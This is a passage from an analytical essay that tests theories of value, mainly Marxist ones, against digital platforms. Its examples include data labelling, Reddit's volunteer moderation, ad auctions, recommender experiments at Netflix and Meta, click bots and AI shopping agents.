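| By-products, such as drivers' location data | None for the data | The company that records them |

### How software assembles the pieces

Suppose a company wants to train a model to recognise cyclists and has a million street photographs. It writes instructions and chooses the categories. Software divides the job into single questions, such as whether a photograph contains a cyclist, sends each question to several workers, and takes the majority answer. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five 94.2%. The software also adds photographs whose answers the client already knows,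 and drops workers who get too many of them wrong.

Workers do the recognising, while the software distributes the tasks and counts and compares the answers. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) traces the theory behind this arrangement to Harry Braverman, who argued in the 1970s that managers keep the planning for themselves and leave workers with narrow, repetitive steps. *Digital Labour in a Turbulent Era* (Tubaro, 2026) describes research by Milagros Miceli and Adio Dinika, who found that strict instructions and fixed categories impose the client's view on labellers. Voting cannot correct this, because careful workers who are told that someone pushing a bicycle is not a cyclist will all give the same answer, whatever they think.

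When several workers label the same item and the majority answer is kept, a worker who is outvoted has spent as long on the task as the others. Marx counted the cotton that a mill normally wastes towards the value of the yarn. By the same reasoning, if it normally takes three labels to get one reliable answer, the labour spent on all three counts towards the value of that answer, even when one of the labels is wrong.

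Wikipedia editors choose for themselves which articles to change, and the software stores every version. Other editors then keep, alter or undo each change, so later edits check contributions much as voting checks labels. People write the text, judge the sources and argue about both, while bots undo obvious vandalism and repair links. The bots' share of all edits is a poor guide to their share of the work. If a bot makes 900 edits to correct date formats while volunteers make 100 edits that each add a new paragraph, the bot makes 90% of the edits but adds no new information.

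Reddit consists of thousands of communities called subreddits, where volunteer moderators set the rules, remove posts and ban troublemakers. Bots can remove posts that break simple rules, such as a ban on certain words, and leave doubtful cases to the moderators.

Websites use reCAPTCHA, a short test owned by Google, to keep out bots. Early versions showed each visitor two words. One had a known answer and was used to check the visitor. The other was a word from a scanned book that text-recognition software had failed to read, and the system accepted a reading once enough visitors agreed on it. Later versions asked people to pick out objects in photographs. According to Casilli's *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the answers have improved both text recognition for Google Books and the self-driving cars of Waymo, Google's sister company. If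 a million people spend ten seconds each on the test, they supply about 2,800 hours of work.

An Uber driver's phone sends her position without her doing anything. Software can divide her trip into points, combine them with other drivers' points to estimate the speed of traffic, and ignore readings that don't fit. Casilli says Uber uses such data to match drivers with passengers, plan routes and develop autonomous vehicles.

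reCAPTCHA answers and Uber drivers' location data are both by-products, but only the answers look like labour. The website sets its visitor a task and shuts her out if she does it badly, whereas the driver's phone reports her position while she does other work. An hour of her driving gives Uber both a commission and a record of the roads. In Marx's theory that hour would still count only once, but the driver could object that she is paid only for the ride.

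### Heteromation

Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, who study computing and society, object to the idea that machines simply replace people. In *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, they argue that older technology aimed to keep people out of a process at nearly every point, whereas newer technology pushes critical tasks onto its users. They use the term heteromation for systems that rely on unpaid or cheap labour to do the necessary human work. Their examples in *Automation and Heteromation* (Nardi and Ekbia, 2017) include supermarket self-checkouts, citizen science, Yelp reviews, and Amazon's microtask market, Mechanical Turk, where they say workers earned about $2 an hour. *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (Nemer and Sobral, 2025) applies the idea to the people who label data and check facts for AI companies.

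This is a fair description of how many supposedly automatic systems work. But Ekbia and Nardi (2018) also write in *From Form to Content* that heteromation "seems to verify" Marx's labour theory of value. Heteromation shows only that these systems need people, just as the two-good economy needed computing.

Low pay is also part of the definition of heteromation. If Amazon raised the pay for labelling from $2 to $30 an hour, the work would no longer count as heteromation, even though people and machines would divide it exactly as before. The term therefore combines a claim about what causes the output with a complaint about who benefits. The complaint is often justified, especially at $2 an hour, but it does not depend on labour being the source of value.

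### Casilli and the hidden part of every job

The sociologist Antonio Casilli uses "digital labour" for an even wider range of activities, from driving for Uber to posting on Instagram. In his account, platforms break all of them into small standard tasks and turn them into data, processes he calls taskification and datafication.

Casilli thinks every job has a conspicuous part and an inconspicuous one, an idea he takes from the legal scholar Jethro Lieberman, who wrote in 1970 about "inconspicuous production". A lawyer argues in court but also files papers. A courier delivers meals but also repairs his bicycle, and a worker on Mechanical Turk also has to train, search for tasks and sort out payments. Casilli argues that companies automate the conspicuous part of a job and make the rest harder to notice, so that it goes unpaid.

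Hidden time can greatly reduce hourly pay. If a labeller completes $3 worth of tasks in an hour but needs another half an hour to find them, she earns $2 an hour. Cini (2023), in *How algorithms are reshaping the exploitation of labour-power*, argues that platforms' algorithms create such unpaid time when they allocate and monitor tasks. He considers this a third way of extracting surplus value, besides longer or harder work and cheaper goods for workers. A third category seems unnecessary, since an extra half an hour without pay looks like a longer working day. Some hidden time also adds no value, as when ten labellers race to claim the same task and nine of them lose time without producing a label.

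Comor's objection to Fuchs, that a category which covers everything explains little, could also be made against Casilli's concept. Tubaro reports a similar warning from Alessandro Gandini, who thinks that broad uses of "digital labour" weaken the original Marxist concept. Casilli can partly answer this, because he mainly wants to win recognition and better conditions for these workers, not to measure value.

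Casilli's prediction that full automation may be unattainable is less secure. He argues that models will always need fresh data from people, and that tasks requiring common sense are the hardest to automate. His example, from a 2020 article about the language model GPT-3, is the question of how many feet fit in a shoe, which current models answer easily. Models may still need people to supply information about changes in the world, but that is a much smaller role than the one he describes.

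### The algorithm as a transmitting mechanism

Marx divided a factory machine into three parts. A motor, such as a steam engine, supplies the force. A transmitting mechanism of shafts, belts and gears regulates and distributes the motion. The working machine, such as a loom, acts on the material. *The Machine System of Digital Labor Platforms* (2023) finds the same parts in a platform, with the technology firm as the motor, the algorithm as the transmitting mechanism, and the workers' app as the working machine. Uber's algorithm distributes ride requests among drivers as a shaft distributes motion among looms. It also carries records of each driver's braking, acceleration and speed back to the company.

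Marx called factory workers the "living appendages" of the machinery because they helped it wherever it could not run on its own. The comparison fits microworkers especially well. Those who label images, for example, step in where software fails, and the client may never learn who they are.

F. Gnisa objects that platforms, unlike factory machinery, only coordinate producers and take no part in production. *The Machine System of Digital Labor Platforms* replies that factory machinery also allocates work, because it dictates which tasks people perform and how they cooperate. The reply is reasonable, though factory machinery also powers the tools workers use, which Uber's algorithm does not do.

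The comparison works less well for the motor. A steam engine powers everything else in the mill, but Uber's drivers supply their own effort and fuel, and usually the car. It would be more accurate to call the drivers the motor and Uber the owner of the transmission belt. This version should suit a Marxist, since a belt passes on force without creating any, just as constant capital passes on value. But the analogy only illustrates Marx's theory and doesn't prove it. A believer in machinic surplus value could reply that the engine can't drive the looms without the belt.

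The essay also calls platforms rentiers while holding that they appropriate drivers' surplus labour, but these are different relationships. A company that only charges drivers for access resembles the owner of the waterfall, while one that directs their work resembles an employer. When drivers try to stop, Uber's app displays a message that demand is high and a prompt to confirm that they want to go offline. This looks more like the conduct of an employer, since the owner of a waterfall has no reason to care whether the manufacturer keeps working.

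### What moderators' hours are worth

Fuchs imagined a strike by Facebook's users. Reddit's moderators staged something similar in 2015, when they closed thousands of subreddits to protest against poor tools and support. Unlike shoppers boycotting a supermarket, they withdrew a service. Because other companies pay people to perform that service, it is possible to put a price on the moderators' time.

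Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, collected logs of moderators' actions, which are normally private, from 126 subreddits. A bot had already made the logs of 84 of these public. The researchers also invited the moderators of 400 randomly chosen subreddits, 36 of which agreed to take part, and recruited six more subreddits through those moderators. After the researchers removed bots, the logs contained more than 800,000 actions by more than 900 people.

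The logs record when each action ended but not how long it took. Li and colleagues therefore estimated the duration from the gap since the moderator's previous action. If the gap was longer than 60 seconds, they assumed that the moderator had taken a break, and used her median time for actions of that type instead. They then used public information, such as how often moderators posted official comments, to extend the results to all 21,522 active moderators. They estimated that the moderators together worked 466 hours a day in 2020, or about 170,000 hours a year. A separate check gave a range of 359 to 611 hours a day.

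To price these hours, they looked up what content moderators charge on the freelance site Upwork.

| Hourly rate | Value of a year's moderation | Share of Reddit's 2019 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $6 (median, Philippines) | $1.0m | 0.8% |
| $10 (median, worldwide) | $1.7m | 1.4% |
| $20 (median, United States) | $3.4m | 2.8% |
| $26 (mean, United States) | $4.4m | 3.7% |

*The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreements between moderators, still cites the figure of $3.4m as a minimum. The figure leaves out time spent answering messages, discussing difficult cases and writing bots. The 60-second rule also undercounts the time spent on slow decisions, so a moderator who reads a long quarrel for five minutes before removing one comment gets credit for only a fraction of that time.

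Even so, each active moderator logged an average of only about 78 seconds a day, or roughly eight hours a year, and in the sample the busiest tenth of moderators did 68% of the work. Reddit had about 52 million daily users at the time, of whom only about one in 2,400 was an active moderator. The earlier example supposed that one user in a hundred on the invented platform spends 50 hours a year on clear cases of work. For unpaid work on Reddit to approach that level, most of it must consist of writing posts and comments, which is harder to classify as labour.

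Reddit has since grown much larger. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, puts its revenue for the year to September 2026 at about $3.09 billion and its daily users at 130.3 million. If moderators' hours had grown in line with daily users, they would now be worth about $8.5m at $20 an hour, or less than 0.3% of that revenue.

None of these figures measures how much revenue depends on moderators. The estimate covers the wages Reddit saves, but advertisers might abandon a site full of spam and abuse regardless of how much cleaning it up would have cost. Li and colleagues accept that the revenue from removing a harmful post is very hard to determine. The saved wages also exclude any surplus value. If moderators produced surplus value at the invented platform's rate of 133%, $3.4m of wages would correspond to about $4.5m of surplus value.

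### What AI companies pay for posts

Reddit also sells access to what its users write. Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) reported in July that the company was debating whether to renew a $60m agreement with Google. That sum is nearly 18 times the estimated price of a year's moderation in 2020. According to Rijo, Reddit's "other revenue", which includes licensing posts to AI companies, was $48m in the third quarter of 2026, up 35% on the year before. That is about 37 cents per daily user, compared with $6.50 from advertising.

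The people who wrote the posts do not share in this money. Like the waterfall's owner, Reddit can charge because it can keep others out. It plans to test a version of the site that only logged-in users can read, partly to stop AI companies from copying posts without permission, as Vargas (2026) explains in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*.

The licence fee is an imprecise measure of what the posts are worth, because it may partly compensate Reddit for lost advertising. Google's AI can answer a question from Reddit posts without sending the reader to Reddit, so Reddit has fewer readers to show advertisements to. Reddit has warned that its daily users could fall by a low double-digit percentage in the last quarter of 2026 if visits from search engines continue to decline. If all users brought in the same amount, a 10% fall would reduce revenue by about $85m a quarter, which is more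 than all its revenue from sources other than advertising. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because people who log in and use the app account for more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience.

### Hard cases

Three cases show where the theories disagree: a volunteer encyclopedia that sells nothing, though its text is used to train commercial models; a moderator whose bot does most of the removals; and a paid labeller who passes her tasks to an AI model. The table gives each theory's apparent answer to who creates value in each case, though the theory's supporters may not have discussed that case.

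| Theory | Encyclopedia editor | Moderator with a bot | Labeller with an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | The editor, once a company sells a model trained on the text | The moderator, including the time spent writing the bot | The labeller |
| Sørensen | Nobody, as the text is not for sale | The moderator, if Reddit sells advertising space that depends on her work | The labeller |
| Robinson | Nobody, though companies take wealth that the editor produced | Nobody, as far as the work only helps to sell advertising | The labeller, unless the labels only help to sell something |
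| Ekbia and Nardi | The editor | The moderator | The labeller, as long as the system needs her |
| Markelj and Celis Bueno | Editors and machines together | Moderator and bot together | Labeller and model together |

Li and colleagues note that GPT-3 depended on text that Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's users had volunteered, so such text helps companies make things they sell. Under Fuchs's premise that activity is productive if it helps to produce a commodity for capital, writing a Wikipedia article in 2005 would, oddly, have been unproductive until a company trained a model on the article years later. Sørensen's view avoids this result because the article's author never organised her work around a sale.

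Autonomists could say that AI companies collect rent on the general intellect. Reddit's posts could be a source of such rent, because a company with a licence to use them has data its rivals lack. Wikipedia's text yields no rent because it is open to every competitor, as are the links that PageRank counts.

Companies profit from the editor's work and she gets nothing, which makes Ekbia and Nardi's verdict easy to reach. It is less clear whether she has a grievance, because she chose to give her work to everyone, including companies. She would have a stronger grievance if AI answers drew away so many readers that the encyclopedia could no longer recruit new editors.

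Suppose a subreddit moderator deals with 1,000 bad posts a month, at 30 seconds each. This takes her 8 hours and 20 minutes, worth about $167 at $20 an hour. She then spends ten hours writing a bot that removes 900 of the posts, which leaves her with 50 minutes of work a month, worth about $17. Li and colleagues' method would leave out both the bot's removals and the ten hours, so the estimated value of her work would fall by 90% even though the subreddit stayed just as clean.

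This is a serious fault if the estimate is meant to show how useful she is. As a measure of labour time, the estimate is nearly right, because moderation now takes less labour. Its main error is that it ignores the ten hours. Marx would treat the bot like any other machine, though Reddit never had to buy it. Wright could cite her as an example of a human working smarter, although an AI model could now write such a bot on request.

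The bot makes 90% of the removals, but this figure is a poor measure of its share of the moderating, because the moderator decided what it should remove and users complain to her when it removes a harmless post. Heteromation theory describes this well, because the system still needs a person to take responsibility for what it does, and Reddit does not pay her to do so.

A worker who labels photographs by hand for two cents each can label 100 an hour and earn $2. With an AI model she can label 1,000 an hour and earn $20, or $18 after paying $2 for the model. In Marx's terms, the model adds only its own cost to the value of the labels. She earns more because, like the first weaver with a power-loom, she can still charge a price set by other people's slower work. When most labellers use models, the price of a label will fall and her advantage will disappear.

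If a worker merely copies out the model's answers, the system no longer needs her, and heteromation reverts to ordinary automation with a middleman. Casilli could reply that she still does inconspicuous work, since she has to choose the model, correct its failures and perhaps hide it from the client. But hiding the model is useful only to her, and it is hard to see how it could add value to the labels.

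The client may be getting less accurate labels than it realises. Suppose three labellers all use the same model, which is right 80% of the time. They make the same mistakes, so their majority is right only 80% of the time, instead of the 89.6% expected from three independent labellers with the same accuracy. The client would not detect this by testing them on photographs with known answers, because each labeller still scores as well as an honest one. This complicates the theory of machinic surplus value, because connecting labellers to the same machine makes them faster but removes the independence that made the crowd more accurate than its members.

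A client who wanted to know which jokes people find funny would lose even more, because the model's answers might be useless for that purpose. For Marx, a thing that is no use to anyone has no value, however much labour went into it.

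## Advertising driven by engagement

People who label photographs or moderate a forum know they are producing something, but most people on Facebook or Instagram are just passing the time. The company uses software to turn that time into advertising revenue.

### The loop

When a user opens a social media app, the ranking software selects posts it could show her and predicts how likely she is to watch, share or comment on each. It puts the posts she is most likely to engage with at the top, which tends to keep her scrolling. It then compares its predictions with what she did. If it predicted a 20% chance that a video about running would hold her attention and she watched to the end, it will rate similar videos slightly higher for her and for people like her. The same records help to predict which advertisements she will click on, and so how much the company can earn from advertising space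 between posts.

Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reports that the company showed 14% more advertisements in the quarter to June 2026 than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each. Together these increases account for the 27% rise in its advertising revenue, since 1.14 × 1.12 is about 1.28. Meta attributes the extra advertisements to more users, more engagement and changes in how many it shows, and the higher price partly to advertisements that perform better. A theory that counts users' hours can help explain the increase in advertisements, but it is much less useful for explaining the increase in price.

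Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* that recommendations change what people consume, which changes the data that train later recommendations. If the software never shows the woman an opera, it gets no data on whether she enjoys opera. Because the software helps to cause the clicks it records, it is hard to treat data as a raw material that users supply and software refines.

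The loop is also a problem for Robinson, who has to separate the work of selling advertisements from the work of running a service. Meta is building models that rank ordinary posts and advertisements together. An engineer who improves such a model makes the service more entertaining and the advertisements more effective with the same change, so nobody could divide her hours between the two kinds of work.

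### An auction

Most large platforms auction their advertising space. Suppose companies A and B want the same space on the invented platform. A bids $2 a click and B bids $1, each bidding what a click is worth to it. However, only 1% of the people who see A's advertisement click on it, compared with 3% for B's.

If the platform ranks the companies by their bids, A wins. The winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, so A pays $1 for each click. A thousand views bring ten clicks, and the platform earns $10.

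If the platform instead multiplies each bid by the predicted click rate, A's bid is worth 2 cents a view and B's is worth 3 cents, so B wins. B has to pay 2 cents a view to beat A, which comes to $20 for a thousand views, or about 67 cents for each of its 30 clicks. Revenue has doubled, although people have seen no more advertisements and have spent no more time on the platform, apart from the few seconds it takes to click 20 more times.

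Better prediction does not always raise revenue. Suppose B sells running shoes, half of the thousand people are runners, and the platform learns to tell who they are. Runners click on B's advertisement 6% of the time, and nobody else clicks on it. Both groups click on A's advertisement 1% of the time. B wins the runners for the same 2 cents a view, but A wins everyone else and pays nothing, because B's bid for them is now worth nothing.

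| Per thousand views | Ranked by bid | Ranked by bid × average click rate | Ranked by bid × each group's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | A | B | B for runners, A for the rest |
| Clicks | 10 | 30 | 35 |
| Worth of the clicks to advertisers | $20 | $30 | $40 |
| Platform's revenue | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Gain left to advertisers | $10 | $10 | $30 |

The clicks are now worth twice as much as at the start, but the platform earns only $10, because its better predictions have removed the competition that kept the price up. Platforms can guard against this by setting minimum prices and attracting more bidders. If a second shoe company bid 90 cents and had the same click rates as B, B would pay 5.4 cents a view for the runners, and the platform would earn $27.

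### Where the extra $10 comes from

Robinson's theory fits the auction well. When the platform starts to use average click rates, the winner's clicks become worth $10 more, and the platform takes the whole $10. Robinson would call this a larger deduction from the advertisers' surplus value, paid to a firm that has become better at finding them customers. When the platform learns to recognise runners, it gets even better at finding customers, but the advertisers keep the gain.

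Tonak could accept the same figures and say that the employees who wrote the formula made a better product. The difficulty with this explanation is that multiplying a bid by a click rate takes very little labour, yet the company gains from it in every auction. Any platform can copy the formula, but rivals cannot easily copy the records the company uses to estimate click rates. If the $10 lasts, much of it is therefore probably rent.

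Fuchs would presumably reply that users spend the same number of hours, so the value is the same and only the price has changed. That is consistent, but it doesn't explain why revenue doubled. He could add that earlier users produced the predictions, since a platform has to show people an advertisement to learn that 3% of them click on it. This is true, but the platform may have had those click records for years while it ranked companies by their bids and earned $10.

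Arvidsson and Colleoni might be able to explain why more people click on B's advertisement than on A's, perhaps because users trust B's brand. But B's reputation is the same under all three rankings.

Markelj and Celis Bueno could describe the extra $10 as a surplus from connecting past clicks with present bids. The platform's new ability to recognise runners is a problem for their theory, because it connects people with advertisements more effectively but halves the revenue. Amplification can therefore increase while profit falls, so a theory of amplification must also account for competition to explain what a platform earns.

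Bilić (2018), in *A Critique of the Political Economy of Algorithms*, argues that Google, which earned 99% of its revenue from advertising in 2004 and 88% in 2016, produces two main commodities, an audience commodity and an algorithmic one. The $20 can't be split into $10 for the audience and $10 for the algorithm, however, because an advertiser in the auction buys only a chance of a click, and both the people and the software contribute to that chance. Earning the first $10 already required software to run the auction, and earning the second $10 requires the same thousand people.

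### Replacing the recommender at Netflix

The effect of a recommendation algorithm is hard to measure because a good one shows people things they would probably have chosen anyway. If a fan of dating shows watches the one at the top of her screen, the recommendation may have made no difference.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) tackles this problem with 35 days of viewing data from about two million American Netflix users in early 2025. In its model, each of roughly 7,000 titles has a weight for each user that depends on what she has watched before. Not watching Netflix has a weight of 1. The chance that she picks a title on a given day is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Recommending a title multiplies its weight by a factor that depends on the title and its place on the screen, but not on the user.

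The consequences are easiest to see with a single title whose weight doubles when Netflix recommends it.

| Weight of the title for this user | Chance of watching | Chance if recommended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 17 points |
| 20 | 95% | 98% | 2 points |

A recommendation has little effect on people who are very unlikely or almost certain to watch a title. It has the most effect on people who are undecided, so a recommender that can identify them is worth much more than one that recommends titles at random.

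The researchers estimated the weights using Netflix's deliberate randomisation of part of what it shows people, so that two users with the same history can see different titles by chance. They checked the model against a separate experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, Netflix showed each group more titles from one category, such as films or series. The model's predictions of where viewers would go instead correlated at 0.86 with where they went.

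The last step was to run the model with other recommenders. The oldest kind of personalised recommender in the comparison uses matrix factorization. This method describes each user and title with a short list of numbers, then recommends titles whose numbers match the user's. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), a team adapted it to win a $1 million prize from Netflix in 2009.

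| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement | Change in how concentrated viewing is |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Engagement here means the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Even random recommendations would preserve 84% of it, partly because people could still search and return to unfinished series. Zielnicki and colleagues think the losses would probably be larger, since users who kept seeing poor suggestions would stop trusting them. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it.

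They also compare a viewer whom Netflix chose for a recommendation with an average viewer who did not receive it. The chosen viewer is much more likely to watch the title, but 51.3% of the difference would remain without any recommendation, because she already liked that kind of title. Another 6.8% is the effect the recommendation would have on anyone, and 41.9% is its additional effect on the people Netflix chose. Crediting the algorithm with the whole difference would therefore overstate its effect by about a factor of two. The 41.9% depends partly on the assumption that a recommendation multiplies everyone's weight by the same factor, which the researchers caution is a simplification.

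None of these percentages is a share of revenue. Netflix earns its money mainly from subscriptions, and a subscriber pays the same whether she watches every evening or twice a month, so better recommendations bring in money mostly by reducing cancellations. On a platform funded by advertising, an extra half hour of scrolling immediately gives the company more ad space to sell.

### Other experiments

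Aridor and colleagues ran a simpler test on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but does not show them. For each of more than 1,000 users, they randomly divided the 750 films that the site ranked highest into three groups. For six months, the site recommended films from only the first group. The researchers surveyed users about films in the first and second groups, which drew attention to the second group without recommending it. They neither recommended nor asked about films in the third group.

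Users watched about 3% of the films the site recommended, about 1.4% of those that appeared only in the surveys, and 1.2% of those in the third group. Chance determined which films the site recommended, so taste cannot explain the difference. Attention explains only a little of it. When users were unsure about a film, the recommendation moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction of how much they would like it.

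The MovieLens algorithm gives people useful information, and they act on it. But nobody sells advertising aimed at them, so the algorithm earns no profit, however well it works. In Marx's terms it has a use-value, and a commercial platform could use the same software in its business.

For platforms funded by advertising, Zielnicki and colleagues cite earlier research in which recommendations increased viewing on YouTube and reading on Google News. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) came closer to removing an algorithm altogether in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months around the 2020 American election, they gave consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms than those who kept the ranked feed. Time spent is more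 closely tied to revenue on Facebook than on Netflix, but the experiment tested only the ranking of posts, which is one part of the loop.

### What Meta reports

Meta tests changes to its ranking models and tells investors about some of the gains. Meta (2025) credited its recommendation systems with 5% more time spent on Facebook and 10% more on Threads in the third quarter of 2025. The trade news site PPC Land reports that, in a test that quarter, a new model for ranking advertisements raised conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) on Instagram by more than 2%. PPC Land also reports that changes to another model raised clicks on Facebook advertisements by 3.5% in the following quarter.

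The gains for the second quarter of 2026 were larger. Meta said that improved models of its users, combined with its model for ranking advertisements, had produced 8.3% more clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook. If both figures refer to the same advertisements, each click became about 7% more likely to lead to a conversion.

Changes to the ranking of ordinary videos tend to have smaller effects. In the same quarter, Meta's largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, raised the number of visits to Instagram by 0.15%. It would take 64 improvements of that size to raise visits by 10%. Ranking as a whole may still have a large effect, because this gain measures only what one change added to the existing ranking.

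Clicks and conversions also don't measure revenue. When the invented platform became able to identify runners, clicks rose from 30 to 35 but revenue fell by half. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026) notes that Meta credited AI with helping its results in the third quarter of 2026 but did not say how much of its revenue increase came from AI.

Meta also said that advertisers who used its AI assistant's recommendations got nearly 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion, and raised their spending by 9% compared with similar businesses. This is weaker evidence than a randomised test, because businesses already planning to expand may have been more willing to try the assistant.

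The systems behind these gains are expensive. Meta (2026) reports that revenue in the third quarter was 26% higher than a year earlier but that operating profit was 37% lower. Without the $9.89 billion charge for the settlement over teenagers' mental health, operating profit would have risen by about 11%, less than half as fast as revenue. Much of the spending was for other AI products, so we cannot count all of it as a cost of better ranking. But under any theory of value, a ranking model that brought in an extra $1 billion and cost $900 million to run would add only $100 million to profit.

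### Effects are not shares

Suppose a platform earns $100m from its users and its ranking algorithm together. With the same users and an unranked feed, it would earn $60m. With the algorithm and no users, it would earn nothing. Removing the users would therefore cost the platform $100m, and removing the algorithm would cost it $40m. These losses add up to $140m because each includes the $40m that the platform earns only when it has both users and the algorithm.

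Shapley's method avoids this double counting by averaging over the two possible orders:

| Order | Users add | Algorithm adds |
|---|---|---|
| Users, then algorithm | $60m | $40m |
| Algorithm, then users | $100m | nothing |
| Average | $80m | $20m |

The answer depends heavily on what replaces the algorithm. If we set Netflix's current engagement at 100, its users would produce 84 with random recommendations, 88 with a list of popular titles and 96 with matrix factorization, a method that was winning prizes in 2009. The same method of calculation then gives the current recommender a share of 8, 6 or 2. None of these shares is wrong, because each compares the recommender with a different alternative, from no useful recommendations (8) to matrix factorization (2).

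Each contributor's share also depends on whether we divide the platform's revenue or the clicks' value to advertisers. On the invented platform, the software that predicts each group's clicks gets no share of the revenue, which is $10 whether the platform uses the predictions or ranks ads by bids alone. But the predictions double the clicks' value to advertisers, from $20 to $40, and the software's Shapley share of that $40 is $10. A shareholder and an advertiser could therefore apply the same method to the same auction and disagree about whether the software contributed anything.

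The boundary between users and algorithm is not very clear either. When Zielnicki and colleagues trained their own model on only about 1% of their users, its fit to the experimental results was nearly 60% worse. A trained model is built partly from users' past behaviour, so some of the $20m attributed to the algorithm could equally be attributed to the people whose viewing trained it.

Even if everyone agreed on the inputs and the comparison, the shares would divide revenue, not labour time. If engineers could write the same ranking algorithm in half the hours, it would contain half as much labour, but its share would still be $20m. If users had to spend twice as long on the platform to bring in the same $100m, Fuchs would count twice as much labour from them, but their share would still be $80m. A follower of Marx can therefore accept these shares as a description of what causes the revenue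 and still hold that the algorithm creates no value.

### Advertisements shown to bots

Some visitors to a platform are bots, programs that can load pages and click on advertisements as people do. Suppose a third of the clicks in the auction come from bots and the advertisers do not know this. B still pays $20, although only 20 of its 30 clicks come from people.

If the advertisers find out about the bots, they will each bid a third less, because a third of the clicks are worthless to them. A's bid is then worth 1.33 cents a view instead of 2 cents, and B has to pay only $13.33. The bots earned the platform an extra $6.67 only while the advertisers didn't know about them.

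Fuchs and Tonak can both explain this easily. Fuchs would say that a bot does not labour, so the $6.67 was a price that did not correspond to any value. Tonak would say that the company sold a defective product, since the advertisers had ordered an audience of people and part of it was software. Robinson would say that the advertisers paid for help with selling that they never received.

This case is harder for Sørensen, because in value-form theory a sale confirms that the labour behind a product counts. B paid for all 30 clicks, and the accounts record the 20 good ones and the 10 bad ones in the same way. The most natural reply is that a sale confirms nothing if the buyer would demand a refund on learning the truth. That seems right, but it means the test must include whether the product was what the buyer took it to be, as well as whether exchange takes place.

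Markelj and Celis Bueno's theory has a different problem, which is that it counts a swindle as a surplus. The bots and the auction software only move $6.67 from the advertisers to the platform, but they meet the standard of amplification because together they bring in money that neither would bring in alone. To exclude such cases, the theory would have to add up the gains and losses of everyone in the network, and it lacks the common unit of measure needed to do so.

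The bots' clicks are worthless because a bot cannot buy the shoes, even if it clicks on the same button as a person and stays on the page for just as long. A person who has no money to spend on shoes is worth hardly more to B than a bot is, however long she watches. This counts against the idea that advertisers pay for watching time as an employer pays for working time. Smythe was closer to the truth when he wrote that advertisers want people of a known age, sex and income.

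### Posts that nobody wrote

Users have so far supplied most of what other users look at. In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that the company's new image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to posts from friends and from creators people do not follow. Meta had argued in 2025 that better recommendations would matter more as AI-generated material increased.

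Suppose the invented platform replaces all its users' posts with generated ones, which cost $50m a year to make, and people still spend 2 billion hours watching. Its profit falls from $400m to $350m. By this measure, users' posts had been saving the company $50m a year, just as volunteer moderators save Reddit the cost of paid ones.

Some of the theories would need more revision than others. For Fuchs, only the data they leave would still distinguish Facebook's users from television viewers, so his theory would come to resemble Smythe's. Tonak could no longer describe users as petty commodity producers who exchange content for access, because they would have no content to exchange, but he could still attribute the surplus value to the employees. Robinson would hardly have to change anything, since for him the posts only attract the people who see the advertisements. Autonomists could still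 count users' past contribution, since the models learned to make videos from what people had posted before.

People might not keep watching if generated material replaced users' posts. A generated video may be as funny as a stranger's, but a generated photograph of a friend's wedding is no substitute for a real one. If engagement held up without users' posts, it would be hard to argue that a platform's value comes from its users' creativity. If people stopped watching, that would support the view that the connections between users matter more than the content they share.

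Costs also differ, because a platform can show a user's joke to a million people for almost nothing, while the advertising revenue from a single viewer has to cover the cost of a video generated only for that person. The hypothetical platform earns 50 cents an hour from each user, so it would lose money if an hour of personal video cost more than that to make. Meta could keep costs down by showing the same generated video to many people, but the video would then be less personal.

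A platform could in principle host machine-generated posts and run bots to watch them. It would record billions of hours of engagement, but advertisers who knew how that engagement was produced would pay nothing for it.

### Agents that browse and buy

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for its user, for example by comparing products on several websites and ordering one. Like a bot, it has no attention for a platform to hold, but it can spend money, which a bot cannot.

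EconoTimes reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's agent, Muse, in its first six weeks. Zuckerberg estimated that about a quarter of them used it on a typical day. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was above $200. Meta has named commerce fees and subscriptions as possible revenue sources but has published no figures.

If the invented platform ran such an agent and charged shops a 3% fee, it would earn $6 on a $200 purchase, as much as it earns from 12 hours of a user's scrolling. Seventeen such purchases a year would bring in slightly more than her 200 hours of scrolling. She might write only a single sentence for each purchase, such as a request for waterproof running shoes under $200.

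This is awkward for anyone who locates a platform's value in its users' time. The sentence is deliberate and useful to the company, unlike a pause over a picture of a dog, but asking for shoes is no more a job than ordering a meal in a restaurant. Fuchs could say that the $6 is a deduction from the shop's surplus value. That is plausible, but it is Robinson's theory, and if it explains the fee for a sale, there is no obvious reason it would not also explain the price of an advertisement.

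The problem is sharper for Smythe's version of the argument, because software agents now do much of the choosing and buying that he counted as the audience's work. If comparing shoes created value when a person did it, a Marxist has to say either that the agent creates value too or that the value has disappeared, even though the shop sells the same shoes for the same price.

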